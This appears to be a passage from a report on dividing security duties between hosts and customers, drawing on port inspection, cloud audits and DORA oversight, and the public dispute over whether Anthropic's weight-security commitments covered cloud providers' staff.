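Suppose that 100 of a million days involve an intrusion, and that each party's alert independently goes off on half of those days and on 1% of the others. The developer alone would face about 10,000 false alerts and 50 real ones. Both alerts would go off on about 125 days, 25 of which would involve an intrusion. Investigators who looked only at those days would find an intrusion in about one in five cases instead of one in 200.

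The host and customer would miss three-quarters of the intrusions if they acted only when both had raised an alert. Pooling alerts is therefore a good way to decide what to investigate first, but each party should still follow up its own strongest warnings.

The result also depends heavily on false alerts being independent, meaning that a false alert at one party does not make one at the other more likely. A nightly backup could break this condition because it reads many files and sends a lot of data out. Suppose when the developer has a false alert, the provider has one too 20% of the time instead of 1%. False pairs then rise from about 100 to about 2,000, and the probability of an intrusion after two alerts falls from 20% to about 1.2%. The developer can prevent much of this by telling the provider when it plans to run backups.

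Even a report of nothing unusual is useful. If the provider checks and finds no alert, the probability falls from 0.5% to about 0.25%. The developer can lower its estimate only if the provider actually checked, so a provider that has no records for the period should say so.

### Should duty follow visibility?

Port law assigns security duties mainly by ownership and control. One alternative is to assign them by visibility, so that whoever can see a danger must deal with it. The Microsoft case gives this some support. Only Microsoft could identify most of the victims, so a duty to find and warn them could not sensibly have fallen on anyone else.

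But a party that sees a danger may be unable to stop it. The State Department saw the intrusion first and had no power over Microsoft's signing key, so a legal duty to end the intrusion would have achieved nothing. It is better to require the party that sees a danger to tell whoever has the control to stop it, and to require that second party to act.

Even a host's duty to inform its customers can conflict with its other obligations. Microsoft knew which personal accounts the intruders had entered, but legal restrictions initially kept it from telling government employers which of their employees were affected, and it recommended that the government obtain a warrant. A host and its customers can avoid some of this delay by agreeing beforehand what the host may disclose and to whom.

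Tying duties to visibility could also discourage record-keeping, because a provider that had to answer for everything in its logs could save money and trouble by logging less. The rule would also need to require each party to collect the records that it can obtain cheaply and that nobody else can. For example, a cloud provider would record access to its management network, and a developer would record who reads the checkpoints.

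A more serious objection is that a host becomes a greater risk to the customer as it sees more of the customer's work. A provider that could read a developer's code and weights to protect them could also leak them, and an intruder who took over the provider's monitoring tools would gain the same access those tools had. Some providers also build AI models themselves or have close partnerships with companies that do, so a developer may not want them to know the size and timing of its next training run. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that even data about the machines can reveal something about the work on them.

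The objection is strong against letting the host inspect content, but weaker against having each party share more of what it already sees. In the calculation above, the provider never learned what was in the files, and the developer never saw the provider's network. Each needed to know only that the other had an alert, roughly when it occurred, and how reliable such alerts usually are.

Technical standards for exchanging such messages already exist. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that providers adopt one called Shared Signals and Events, which lets one service warn another that a log-in session may be risky without having to include anything the user read or wrote. CSIS similarly proposes that port operators receive threat intelligence with the names of the affected companies removed.

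Between a provider and a developer, the exchange could work like this:

1. The provider sends the developer an alert with the machine, the time, the type of event and a confidence rating.
2. The developer compares it with its own alerts and planned work.
3. If the developer cannot explain the event, it asks for more detail, and both parties preserve their logs.
4. If they find an intrusion, each acts on the layers it controls.

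Only the third step may expose anything sensitive, and by then there is a specific reason to share it. In the backup example, the process would end at the second step, and the provider would learn only that the developer had expected the transfer.

Alerts without content are harder to check. A developer that receives only a warning about one machine cannot tell whether the provider's detection rule is any good, and after ten false alarms its staff may stop reading them. The provider should therefore report how often past alerts of each type proved real, which requires the developer to tell it the outcomes. The developer also sends alerts to the provider, but it may hesitate to reveal a suspected problem if it suspects the provider's own staff.

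Companies may also worry about legal liability. A 2015 US law protects those that share technical signs of an attack with each other or the government, but according to the Atlantic Council brief, it lapsed in September 2025 and Congress then extended it only through September 2026. Legal deadlines for reporting incidents do not ensure that companies share weak signals, which are often too uncertain to count as incidents. A contract can require the parties to exchange such signals, but it cannot grant them immunity from claims by outsiders.

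A security warning helps only if the recipient believes it. In 2023 Microsoft warned some victims of an intrusion by email and text message, and several ignored the warnings because they looked like spam. Congressman Don Bacon received an email telling him to change his password and thought it might be fraudulent, so he changed it without using the link. A month later he learned from the FBI that intruders had entered his account. A provider and a developer can agree on an authenticated channel and on who will answer it at night, then send a test alert to check that someone responds.

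## Assurance: checking the other party's share

An AI developer can send a test alert to check whether the cloud provider's night staff respond, but it can't use one to check whether the provider vets its technicians or destroys its broken disks. For duties like these, the developer needs assurance, which is evidence that the other party is doing its share.

In ports, most evidence that the other party is doing its share comes from the state, which approves each terminal's security plan and sends inspectors. Cloud customers mostly get it from reports by auditors the provider has hired. Some customers, especially banks, also have a contractual right to inspect the provider themselves.

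### State inspectors in American ports

An October 2006 law required the U.S. Coast Guard to inspect each regulated port facility at least twice a year, at least once without notice. The agency decided on a full annual inspection and a shorter, unannounced spot check. The Coast Guard reported that it was keeping to this schedule in 2015.

The most detailed evidence on inspection quality is old. For *Maritime Security* (2008), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, analysed inspection records from 2004 to 2006 and visited seven of the Coast Guard's 35 sectors. It could not confirm that every facility had received its annual inspection. Officials estimated that about 3,200 facilities needed one, but the inspection database showed only 2,126 for 2006 and could not list the facilities that inspectors had missed. Local units said they had done all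 the required inspections. Some may have gone unrecorded, but hurricanes and floods had also drawn inspectors away.

The Coast Guard also made about 4,500 spot checks in 2006, but at only about 1,200 facilities. Some units counted driving past as a spot check until new guidance required a visit. Spot checks still produced 44% of the recorded failings in access control, such as open gates and damaged fences, but only 6% of those in record-keeping, partly because an inspector outside the fence cannot check paperwork. GAO also wanted to compare announced and unannounced annual inspections, but inspectors did not have to record which kind they had made until July 2007.

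Of the facilities that inspectors checked in 2006, 36% had at least one recorded deficiency. The true share may have been higher, since inspectors could leave out faults that staff corrected on the spot. At one site, the security officer let the inspection team in without checking anyone's identity. In six of the seven sectors, five or fewer facilities accounted for an average of 61% of the deficiencies.

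Operators fixed more than 80% of the deficiencies without a formal warning or fine. Coast Guard officials believed that theft and trespassing had fallen, but the agency had not measured whether its inspections worked or which local approach worked best. Its records were still a problem in 2025, when GAO found that the Coast Guard could not readily get complete cybersecurity results from its inspections. That will make it harder to learn which faults are common as terminals adopt their new cybersecurity plans.

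A port authority that wants to know how a tenant performed should ask for the Coast Guard's findings, not just an audit. Under American port regulations, an audit is a review of a security assessment or plan, and the owner or operator may carry it out itself.

### What an auditor's report covers

A cloud provider with thousands of customers usually pays an independent firm to test its controls once and shares the results with every customer. A developer that inherits the provider's controls depends heavily on these results.

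In the United States, the usual evidence of a cloud provider's security is a SOC 2 report, which an accounting firm prepares under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The auditor always judges security, and the provider can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of its processing. The provider also decides which services and buildings the report covers, so a customer should check that the data centre it uses is included.

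A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Type 2 is much better evidence for a prospective customer, though it only covers a past period. If the period ended in December and the customer reads the report in September, the provider may offer a letter stating that nothing important has changed. The provider's managers write that letter, and the auditor does not test it.

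Auditors test many controls by sampling, which is a reasonable way to find out whether a process usually works but can miss occasional failures. Suppose a provider closes the accounts of 1,000 departing employees in a year, 50 of them late. An auditor who checks 25 at random has about a 27% chance of finding no late closures. If the provider left just one account open, which may be all a thief needs, the auditor has a 97.5% chance of missing it.

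The report also lists controls that the provider assumes its customers operate, which auditors call complementary user entity controls. Typical examples are removing former employees' access and keeping encryption keys secret. The auditor does not test whether each customer does these things. A developer that has not read this list may be relying on protection that depends on controls it has never put in place.

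The report can also leave out suppliers. If a GPU company rents space in another firm's data centre, the GPU company's auditor may exclude the guards and door locks and refer the reader to the building owner's report, so the developer needs both reports.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body checks that the provider has a working system for identifying risks, choosing controls and correcting failures. The certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter audits in between. It is useful evidence that somebody is in charge of security, but it does not show how well a particular control works, and customers do not usually receive test results with it.

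FedRAMP gives federal agencies more detail, because they can see which controls an assessor tested. But it has struggled to keep up with demand. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) report in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* that delays in approving providers led some agencies to use services that had no authorisation.

### The right to inspect

A customer that does not want to rely on the provider's chosen auditor can ask to send its own. Few customers have the bargaining power to insist, but banks, insurers and other financial firms in the European Union can cite the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). The act has applied since January 2025 and specifies what their contracts with technology suppliers must contain.

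If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must grant "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" to the financial firm, any third party it appoints and its regulator. All three can copy important documents on site. The firm must decide in advance how often to inspect and what to look at, and for complex services it must make sure its auditors have the necessary skills.

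Hosts have good reason to dislike this, because an inspector may see other customers' information. In November 2024 someone asked European regulators how a Finnish telecom operator could promise unrestricted access when Finnish law limits who may handle its customers' communications data. EIOPA's *DORA 134* records that the insurance regulator rejected the question because its question service was not meant for challenges to the law itself. DORA lets the parties agree on "alternative assurance levels" where an inspection would affect other clients' rights, but they must work out what those levels are.

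The number of customers is also a problem. If 5,000 customers each inspected a provider for two days a year, the provider would have about 27 inspections under way on an average day. Each would bring outsiders close to the machines and produce notes on the provider's weaknesses that could help an attacker.

These objections are strong against thousands of separate visits but much weaker against a joint visit by a pool of auditors, which DORA allows. Some providers offer standard DORA annexes to their contracts. Huertas and Schmidt, in *ESAs publish first list of critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*, advise financial firms to check whether these annexes exclude any services or regions, whether they allow site visits, and who pays. The contract can therefore narrow a right that DORA describes as unrestricted.

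An AI developer has to negotiate for such a right because it is not a financial firm. A small developer that rents a few machines will probably have to accept the SOC 2 report. A large one that fills an entire data centre can ask for more, and the provider cannot easily refuse on the ground of other customers' privacy when the building has no other customers.

### Supervising the host directly

DORA also lets regulators examine critical suppliers directly. The three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, jointly decide which suppliers are critical. They consider how many financial firms depend on a supplier, how important those firms are, and how hard the supplier would be to replace.

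ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the first designations on 18 November 2025. The authorities had collected data on financial firms' contracts, assessed the suppliers and given them a chance to respond. Huertas and Schmidt list the 19 companies, some of which the authorities designated through a European subsidiary:

- **Cloud and software:** Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle and SAP.
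- **Data centre space:** Equinix and InterXion.
- **Telecoms:** Colt, Deutsche Telekom and Orange.
- **Financial data:** Bloomberg and LSEG Data and Risk.
- **Technology services:** Accenture, Capgemini, Fidelity National Information Services, Kyndryl, NTT DATA and Tata Consultancy Services.

The list includes companies that rent out data centre space, which is sensible because a bank that splits its work between two cloud providers could find that both run it in the same building. It does not include CoreWeave or any specialist AI developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI.

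One of the three authorities acts as Lead Overseer for each company. It assesses the company's security, including the physical security of its data centres, and can demand documents, carry out inspections and recommend changes. If the company refuses to provide information, blocks an inspection or fails to report what it has done about a recommendation, the Lead Overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover each day for up to six months. For a company with a turnover of $100 billion a year, the maximum is about $2.7 million a day, or $500 million in total.

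A company that honestly reports rejecting a recommendation does not face these fines. The stronger sanction falls on its customers, since national regulators can ultimately require financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service. But the authorities pick these companies partly because they are hard to replace, so regulators may hesitate to give that order.

Oversight is weaker still outside the EU. European inspectors can visit a data centre there only if the company consents and the local authority does not object. Otherwise the Lead Overseer must work from the documents it has. In *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported doubts about how much control European regulators would have over cloud providers. Under DORA, financial firms may use a designated company from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within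 12 months, which gives regulators at least one office they can visit in the EU.

Britain has taken a similar course. According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), regulators were to start overseeing Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle on 13 July 2026. The Treasury later added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. The oversight covers only those of each company's services that are systemically important to finance, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*.

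European incident figures support some oversight of suppliers, though mainly to prevent outages. Financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, and about 29% began with a failure at an outside provider, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. Only about 10% of all the incidents concerned cybersecurity. A regulator focused on outages may learn little about whether someone could copy a customer's files undetected.

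Financial firms remain fully responsible for their own resilience even when a regulator oversees their supplier, and they pass their duties down the supply chain through contracts. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* reports that the European authorities' July 2026 statement on advanced AI put no new legal duties on AI companies. But a bank that uses a developer's model for a critical function must still write DORA's audit rights into the contract. If the developer runs the model on rented machines, it may have promised the bank access to evidence that only its cloud provider holds. The developer would be wise to secure the same rights from the provider before it signs with the bank.

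### What makes a security regime work

Mitch and colleagues at RAND compared American regimes that make companies follow security standards, to find lessons for AI developers. They count seven in their text but list eight, covering nuclear plants, chemical plants, the electricity grid, contractors' classified information, other defence information, federal cloud services, health records and payment cards.

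They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. The interviews were mainly about which protections AI companies find difficult and how the government could help. Relatively few interviewees worked at AI companies at the time, and some federal experts were reluctant to take part during a change of administration.

From the case studies, the researchers identified four elements that a regime needs, and they found examples of what happens when one is weak:

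- **Leadership and institutional capacity.** Someone must have the authority, staff and expertise to run the regime. The office that enforces health-record rules lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023 while complaints rose, and at one point had only 60.
- **Security requirements.** Companies need to know what to protect and how well. The government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade, and some plants no longer found it relevant.
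- **Compliance verification.** Someone must check. Some of the scanning tools used for payment-card certification missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses sometimes passed.
- **Enforcement mechanisms.** Failure must have consequences. The electricity industry's own standards body could not compel companies to comply until Congress gave it that power in 2005, and some had not fully done so.

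Every regime had all four elements to some degree, so the study could not show what happens when one is missing altogether. There was also too little public data to tell which regime gives the best security. The examples are convincing evidence that a weak element causes trouble, but they do not prove that four strong elements would stop a capable thief.

By this measure, American port security has requirements, inspections and penalties, and GAO's doubts were mostly about capacity. A SOC 2 report gives a cloud customer verification but very little enforcement. If the auditor finds a serious failing, the customer can complain or leave, and leaving is expensive for a developer with thousands of GPUs running in one place.

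Mitch and colleagues sketched three regimes for AI developers and a fourth option based on voluntary cooperation. Under the strictest regime, a new body in the Department of Commerce would inspect developers and have government testers try to break in. The two lighter regimes would rely on regular audits by outside assessors, one as a condition of selling to the government and the other as part of an industry certificate. The researchers expected the strictest regime to protect best against foreign states and to cost companies the most. Its break-in tests are an advantage because they can reveal a route that nobody thought to put on an auditor's list.

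### Standards written for other data centres

Auditors need a standard to test against. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compared common standards, including SOC 2, ISO 27001 and NIST's catalogue of controls, with the needs of data centres that train advanced AI models. It concluded that the most widely used standards were not designed for this purpose, but stressed that they work well in the settings they were written for and that many of their controls still apply.

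One gap is in monitoring traffic inside the data centre. Conventional defences focus on data entering and leaving, and inspect traffic at the boundaries between parts of a network. During training, chips exchange huge amounts of data over specialised connections that have no such inspection points. Monitoring tools that suit an office network may also be too slow for this volume.

Another gap concerns checkpoints, which let a developer resume training after a crash but are also portable copies of the model. The Foundation for American Innovation found that existing standards did not sufficiently cover who can read checkpoints or how to detect tampering. An auditor could follow such a standard correctly and still treat a checkpoint like any other large file.

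The management network is a third weak point, because an intruder who takes it over could spread across the whole cluster. The Foundation recommended isolating it and giving it the highest protection. It also proposed starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and adding requirements specific to AI, which is quicker than writing a new standard.

The analysis covered only data centres with a single owner and a single tenant. The Foundation expected other forms of ownership to complicate the problem. On rented machines, for example, the provider runs the management network and the developer decides who can read the checkpoints. Two auditors would then work from standards that fit poorly, and each would see only half of the cluster.

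### When both parties pass

A host and its customer can both pass their audits and the arrangement can still be insecure. Each result usually depends on an assumption about the other party. The provider's auditor finds that the provider's controls work if customers do their part, and the developer's auditor finds that the developer's controls work if the provider does its part. Both findings can be correct while one of the assumptions is false. Even if both parties do everything the auditors expect, there may be a weakness between them that neither auditor was hired to look at.

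GAO saw four places at ports where a neighbour's building or stacked materials would have helped someone climb over a regulated facility's fence. An inspector could have found the fence intact and the gate guarded, and the neighbour may have broken no rule by storing things on its own land. Coast Guard officials said that the regulated facility should identify such dangers in its assessment and address them in its plan. That makes one party responsible for the boundary, which is better than leaving it to nobody. But the plan can miss new dangers, because the Coast Guard approves it for five years and a neighbour can stack containers beside the fence in an afternoon.

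A similar weakness could arise when a developer deletes an old checkpoint. Suppose the developer's auditor samples some deletions and confirms that the files are gone from the developer's storage. The provider keeps deleted files for 30 days in case a customer makes a mistake, and its auditor confirms that they can be restored. Both parties pass, but neither auditor has checked who has permission to restore files. For 30 days, anyone with that permission can bring back a model that the developer believes is gone.

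The developer could look for such gaps in four steps:

1. Take every customer control that the provider's report assumes, and find the test in its own audit that covers it.
2. List what its own audit assumes about the provider, and look for matching tests in the provider's report.
3. Check that the two audits cover the same buildings, services and months.
4. Agree with the provider on a test that crosses the boundary, such as trying to restore a deleted checkpoint from an ordinary technician's account.

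The first three steps need only documents and a few days' work. The fourth needs the provider's cooperation. DORA offers a precedent, since it requires contracts for critical services to oblige the supplier to take part in the financial firm's threat-led penetration tests, in which authorised testers imitate real attackers. These testers can continue from one company's area of responsibility into the other's.

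Most customers use the same storage service with much the same settings, so a provider that cannot test its boundary with every customer could have an auditor test a few standard arrangements from both sides and publish the results. A developer with a custom-built cluster could not rely on those results and would have to pay for its own test. No audit can show what a machine is running today, which is why attestation, a statement signed by the hardware itself, is attractive.

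## Are the host's staff insiders? The dispute over AI model weights

A cloud provider's technicians can touch the machines that hold an AI model's weights, but the model's developer did not hire them, cannot dismiss them and may not know their names. An auditor can check whether the provider vets these technicians, but someone first has to decide whether the developer's security promises cover them.

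An insider is someone whose position gives them access that outsiders lack. A host's technicians fit that description, but many people use the word only for a company's own employees. In November 2025, the difference between these two meanings became central to a public dispute over whether Anthropic was protecting the weights of its model Claude as well as it had promised.

### RAND's five security levels

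RAND's 2024 report on model weights describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each for a stronger kind of attacker. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed the measures a developer would probably need at each level. Every list includes the measures from the levels below. Many of them concern software and staff, but some apply to the building:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures at the site |
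|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Guards keep unauthorised people away from the servers |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Only authorised people enter, and someone logs visitors |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Every route to the machines has two locked doors or staffed checkpoints, and guards sweep the premises about once an hour |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | The machines have their own room, and no one or two people can reach them without further approval |
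| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Armed guards are always present, nobody works on the machines alone, and staff inspect every device about once a week |

A developer that rents machines in someone else's building has to rely on the host for most of this. RAND thinks ordinary cloud data centres meet the SL2 requirement for guards. From SL3, the weights should be on machines that no other organisation uses, and the developer or a high-end security firm, rather than the building's owner, should protect the site. Cloud providers normally guard their own buildings, so a strict reading would rule out the usual arrangement at SL3. RAND suspects that standard cloud services could not provide the isolation that SL4 requires, though a more specialised service might.

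RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but the upper levels are less certain. Some experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

RAND expects an SL3 system to resist insiders, and its examples of insiders are nearly always the developer's own employees. It covers a host's staff mainly through its supplier rules, which require any supplier whose employees could reach sensitive material to have security as good as the developer's. It matters little whether a host's technician counts as an insider, because an SL3 system has to stop both insiders and industrial spies. It mattered much more under Anthropic's policy, in which Anthropic promised less protection against some insiders.

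### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to apply stricter safeguards if a model reaches certain capability thresholds, or if Anthropic cannot yet rule out that it has. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* announced the first such increase, from AI Safety Level 2 to Level 3 (ASL-3), in May 2025. One aim was to prevent the theft of model weights.

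Under the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic committed to evaluate whether its measures made it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, internal employees and state programmes that do not target particular companies. The standard excluded states that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the ability to develop novel attacks.

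On 14 May, eight days before the announcement, Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated" insiders from the standard. The policy applied this term to any insider, regardless of skill, who had access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. The standard still covered other insiders.

Critics objected at the time that outsiders could not know how many employees the exclusion covered. They also pointed out that criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. If Anthropic did not have to withstand a dishonest engineer, it might not withstand a criminal who had stolen that engineer's credentials either.

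### Habryka's argument and the replies

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, set out his case in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025). He published it on the day Anthropic announced a partnership to offer Claude through Microsoft's data centres. His argument has four premises:

1. Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams, including any at the companies that host its weights.
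2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres hold copies of Claude's weights.
3. A senior executive at one of those companies could give an espionage team physical access to the machines.
4. With that access, a competent team could extract the weights.

He concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its policy, and his main concern was whether the policy meant anything. He did not think the company had been especially reckless, and he was unsure whether strong security at Anthropic was good for the world.

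Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, including in the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships. In a later message to Habryka, he said that the May change dealt with the concerns in the post.

A colleague whom Habryka calls Holden also argued that the May change put the scenario outside the policy. He doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft unless AI became far more capable. At this level of capability, he worried mainly about individuals and small groups of terrorists getting hold of a model.

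These replies contain two separate defences. Clinton first said that the hosts' protections were as good as Anthropic had promised. The appeal to the May change implies that Anthropic had not promised to stop this kind of theft. Either defence could be right, but only the second depends on what "insider" means.

### Who counts as an insider?

Habryka took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. A broader reading of the exclusion could cover anyone with access to the machines, whoever employs them. Holden eventually said he meant a third group, people with authorised access to the weights themselves. He did not know why the policy was worded differently. The table shows, for each reading, whether Anthropic promised protection against four kinds of people. The last two kinds are host employees acting on an executive's orders.

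| Possible thief | Only Anthropic's own staff are insiders | Anyone with access to the machines is an excluded insider | Anyone authorised to access the weights is an excluded insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic engineer authorised to access the weights | No | No | No |
| Anthropic employee with no access to the machines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Host technician who can reach the machines but has no authorisation for the weights | Yes | No | Yes |
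| Host employee authorised to access the weights | Yes | No | No |

The policy's wording favours Habryka's reading. Its list of attackers refers to "internal employees", and a separate provision requires Anthropic to document how models will meet the standard in a partner's environment. That provision would be odd if the policy already treated the partner's staff as part of the workforce. Habryka also said between five and fifteen people, and several AI models, agreed with him. Their agreement is weaker evidence because he chose whom to ask and how to phrase the question.

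Holden replied that people with authorised access pose similar problems whoever employs them, citing a CISA definition that he thought supported him. He added that a company has its own reasons to keep this group small and well vetted. His argument is a good reason to plan defences against a host's technicians and a developer's engineers together, but a weaker reason to exclude both from a promise, because the developer can vet and dismiss only its own engineers.

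Habryka estimated that the broad reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, and that readers of the policy would expect it to exclude 50 to 100. Holden thought most of the excluded people worked at Anthropic and doubted that thousands of people at its partners had authorised access to the weights.

Near the end of the exchange, Holden said he thought the promise covered a host's employees who could reach the machines but had no authorisation for the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was well protected against them, though he did not know every detail of how it had vetted its partners' controls. His reading of the promise weakened the defence based on the May change. If the promise covered most of the host's technicians after all, Anthropic had kept it only if they could not get the weights out.

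A different exclusion gives Anthropic a better defence. The policy excludes about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop attacks using previously unknown software flaws. Google and Microsoft both employ specialists who find such flaws. Habryka answered that an attack by a host would not need a novel method and that many other organisations have similar abilities. But the exclusion is based on what a group can do, so it could apply to Google even if Google's team used a simple method. His second answer is stronger, because if three cloud companies were among the ten or so excluded groups, few places would remain for the other organisations with similar abilities.

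His first premise is therefore plausible but not certain. It also leaves out a case that neither side discussed at length, in which a host's technician steals the weights to sell them. Under the narrow reading, the technician is neither an internal employee nor part of a corporate espionage team, so it is unclear whether the promise covers him. Anthropic could clarify this by listing the host's staff among the attackers and stating what protection it offers against them.

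Habryka suggested, in order of preference, that Anthropic make an explicit exception for major cloud providers, choose another word for the people it wanted to exclude, or at least define "insider". An explicit exception would be the most candid option, but readers would also learn from it that the promise does not cover some of the people closest to the weights.

### Could a host take the weights?

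The second premise, that hosts hold the weights, is the easiest to accept. Habryka inferred it from the many cloud regions in which Amazon and Google offered Claude. A provider can route a request from one region to another, so this does not prove that every region has a copy. But his argument needs only one suitable data centre, and Anthropic did not dispute in its replies that its partners ran the model. Habryka also inferred that the data centres were ordinary buildings without special precautions, but he had less evidence for this.

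The third premise is that an executive could arrange physical access. A host controls the doors, cameras and entry logs, and Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic could verify any of them independently. The host could also assign Anthropic a machine somewhere other than where Anthropic expected. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes similar methods. In one, an adversary gains access through a business relationship. RAND's example is the US Justice Department's accusation that Huawei used its legitimate dealings with American companies to steal trade secrets.

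A plot like this would involve more people than one executive and a few specialists. Others would have to let the team in, alter the records and explain any machine downtime. Any of them could report the plot, which makes it riskier for the executive but not impossible.

The fourth premise, that access would be enough, depends on the hardware. Another participant in the discussion pointed to Amazon's Nitro System, which gives the company's staff no way to log in to a customer's machine. A review by the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in that protection. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating its security. A system that allows no log-ins may still be vulnerable to someone who opens the case and attaches equipment to the memory.

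Independent experts share some of his doubts. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on AI chips, which protects data during use, did not defend against physical attacks. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues observe in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) that commercial chip makers still exclude such attacks from the threats they design for. A skilled team with enough time could therefore probably succeed against ordinary equipment. Whether it could succeed against Anthropic's machines depends on arrangements that Anthropic has not made public.

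Habryka also suspected that the new partnership would let a wider range of attackers reach the weights, because he understood Microsoft's data centres to be less secure than Amazon's or Google's, though he said he was not confident of this. The Cyber Safety Review Board's criticism of Microsoft after the 2023 email intrusion gives the suspicion some support, but that investigation concerned a stolen signing key, not physical security.

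### How likely is it?

Habryka estimated a chance of about 50% that at least one of the three companies had an espionage team capable of the theft, and about 6% that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within the next year. Both are personal guesses. There is no useful record of how often cloud companies steal from their customers, since a successful theft might never become known.

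The 6% is the chance of a decision to attempt a theft, so the chance of a successful theft would be lower. But if the risk stayed at 6% every year, the chance of at least one attempt in five years would be about 27%. A developer that expects its models to become more valuable might reasonably prepare for an attempt, even if it thinks one is very unlikely next year.

To show how a theft could become tempting, Habryka imagined a company with 30% of its market value dependent on having the best AI model. Stealing a rival's weights would raise its chance of having that model by 10 percentage points, with a less than 10% chance of being caught. The expected gain would be 3% of the company's value. With a 10% chance of discovery, the theft would pay only if discovery cost the company less than 30% of its value.

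A cloud company might lose more than that, since every customer would wonder whether its own data was safe. Its executives would also risk prison, which a calculation about share prices leaves out. Habryka answered that executives sometimes commit serious crimes under pressure anyway, as in Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. That example shows that a large company can be that reckless, but it is little help in estimating how often this happens.

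Holden's doubts about motive are therefore reasonable, but they do not settle whether Anthropic kept its promise, because the policy named corporate espionage teams without limiting the promise to those likely to attack. A developer that excludes an attacker for lacking a motive should say so in the policy, so that readers can later judge whether the assumption still holds.

### A host that is also a rival

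Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out machines and also develop AI models, so each can be both a developer's host and its competitor. A port authority that ran its own terminal would have a similar conflict, since it could learn about its tenants' business at the gate. But it could not quickly copy a tenant's equipment, whereas a cloud company with a rival's weights could study how the model works or use it to improve its own.

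These companies also have reasons to protect the weights, because they earn money from selling access to Claude, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. An investment does not remove the conflict, however. RAND's SL4 measures include vetting investors, because an investor can use its position to weaken a company's security.

A host could separate the employees who develop its models from those who run its data centres. This would stop a researcher from asking a friendly technician for a copy, but it would not stop an executive who supervises both groups, and Habryka's scenario begins with such an executive. RAND recommends that developers tell their employees how to report suspected illegitimate access, including to the FBI if a senior official is involved. Hosts could do the same for technicians, so that they know whom to call if a manager orders them to open a customer's rack.

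When Google runs its own models in its own data centres, it employs both the engineers and the technicians, so a promise that covers "internal employees" also covers the people who maintain the machines. Anthropic's promise could not work that way on rented machines, so its policy needed a clearer rule for people employed by someone else.

Developers' policies generally give outsiders little to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 risk-management criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores measure written commitments across all kinds of risk, so they do not show which company protects its weights best at a host. The paper also found that vague wording often made it hard to tell whether a company had kept a commitment. The word "insider" caused the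 same problem. Such wording matters more now that California can fine large developers for violating their own policies.

Stelling and colleagues also warn that policies can weaken over time, and that outsiders need a record of the changes and the reasons for them. Anthropic publishes such a record, which helped critics notice the May 2025 exclusion. The dispute concerned version 2.2 of its policy, which Anthropic replaced with version 3.0 in February 2026. The replacement does not settle whether the company had complied with version 2.2.

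### Vetting by access instead of employer

The argument over the word "insider" would matter less if one standard applied to everyone who enters the building. Thiergart and colleagues propose this in their March 2026 draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They thank Jason Clinton, among others, for contributing, though this does not mean he endorses everything in the draft.

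The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as building facilities and designing chips. It builds on NIST's catalogue of controls, so an organisation that already uses the catalogue can see what it would need to add.

Under the draft, systems that can reach protected information belong in a Red Zone, an enclosed area built to standards adapted from those for American intelligence agencies' secure rooms. Every job has one of five sensitivity levels, and these determine who can enter:

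- People with the highest level, SenL-5, can enter without an escort.
- Everyone else, including vendors and people at the second-highest level, needs a SenL-5 holder beside them the whole time.
- Two authorised people must be present at all times, and someone must log everything that an escorted visitor does.

A host's repair worker who enters a Red Zone to fix a cooling unit needs an escort, regardless of how long he or she has worked for the company. The developer's chief executive also needs one unless he or she has SenL-5 clearance. American port rules similarly require escorts for people without the federal port worker's card, whichever company employs them.

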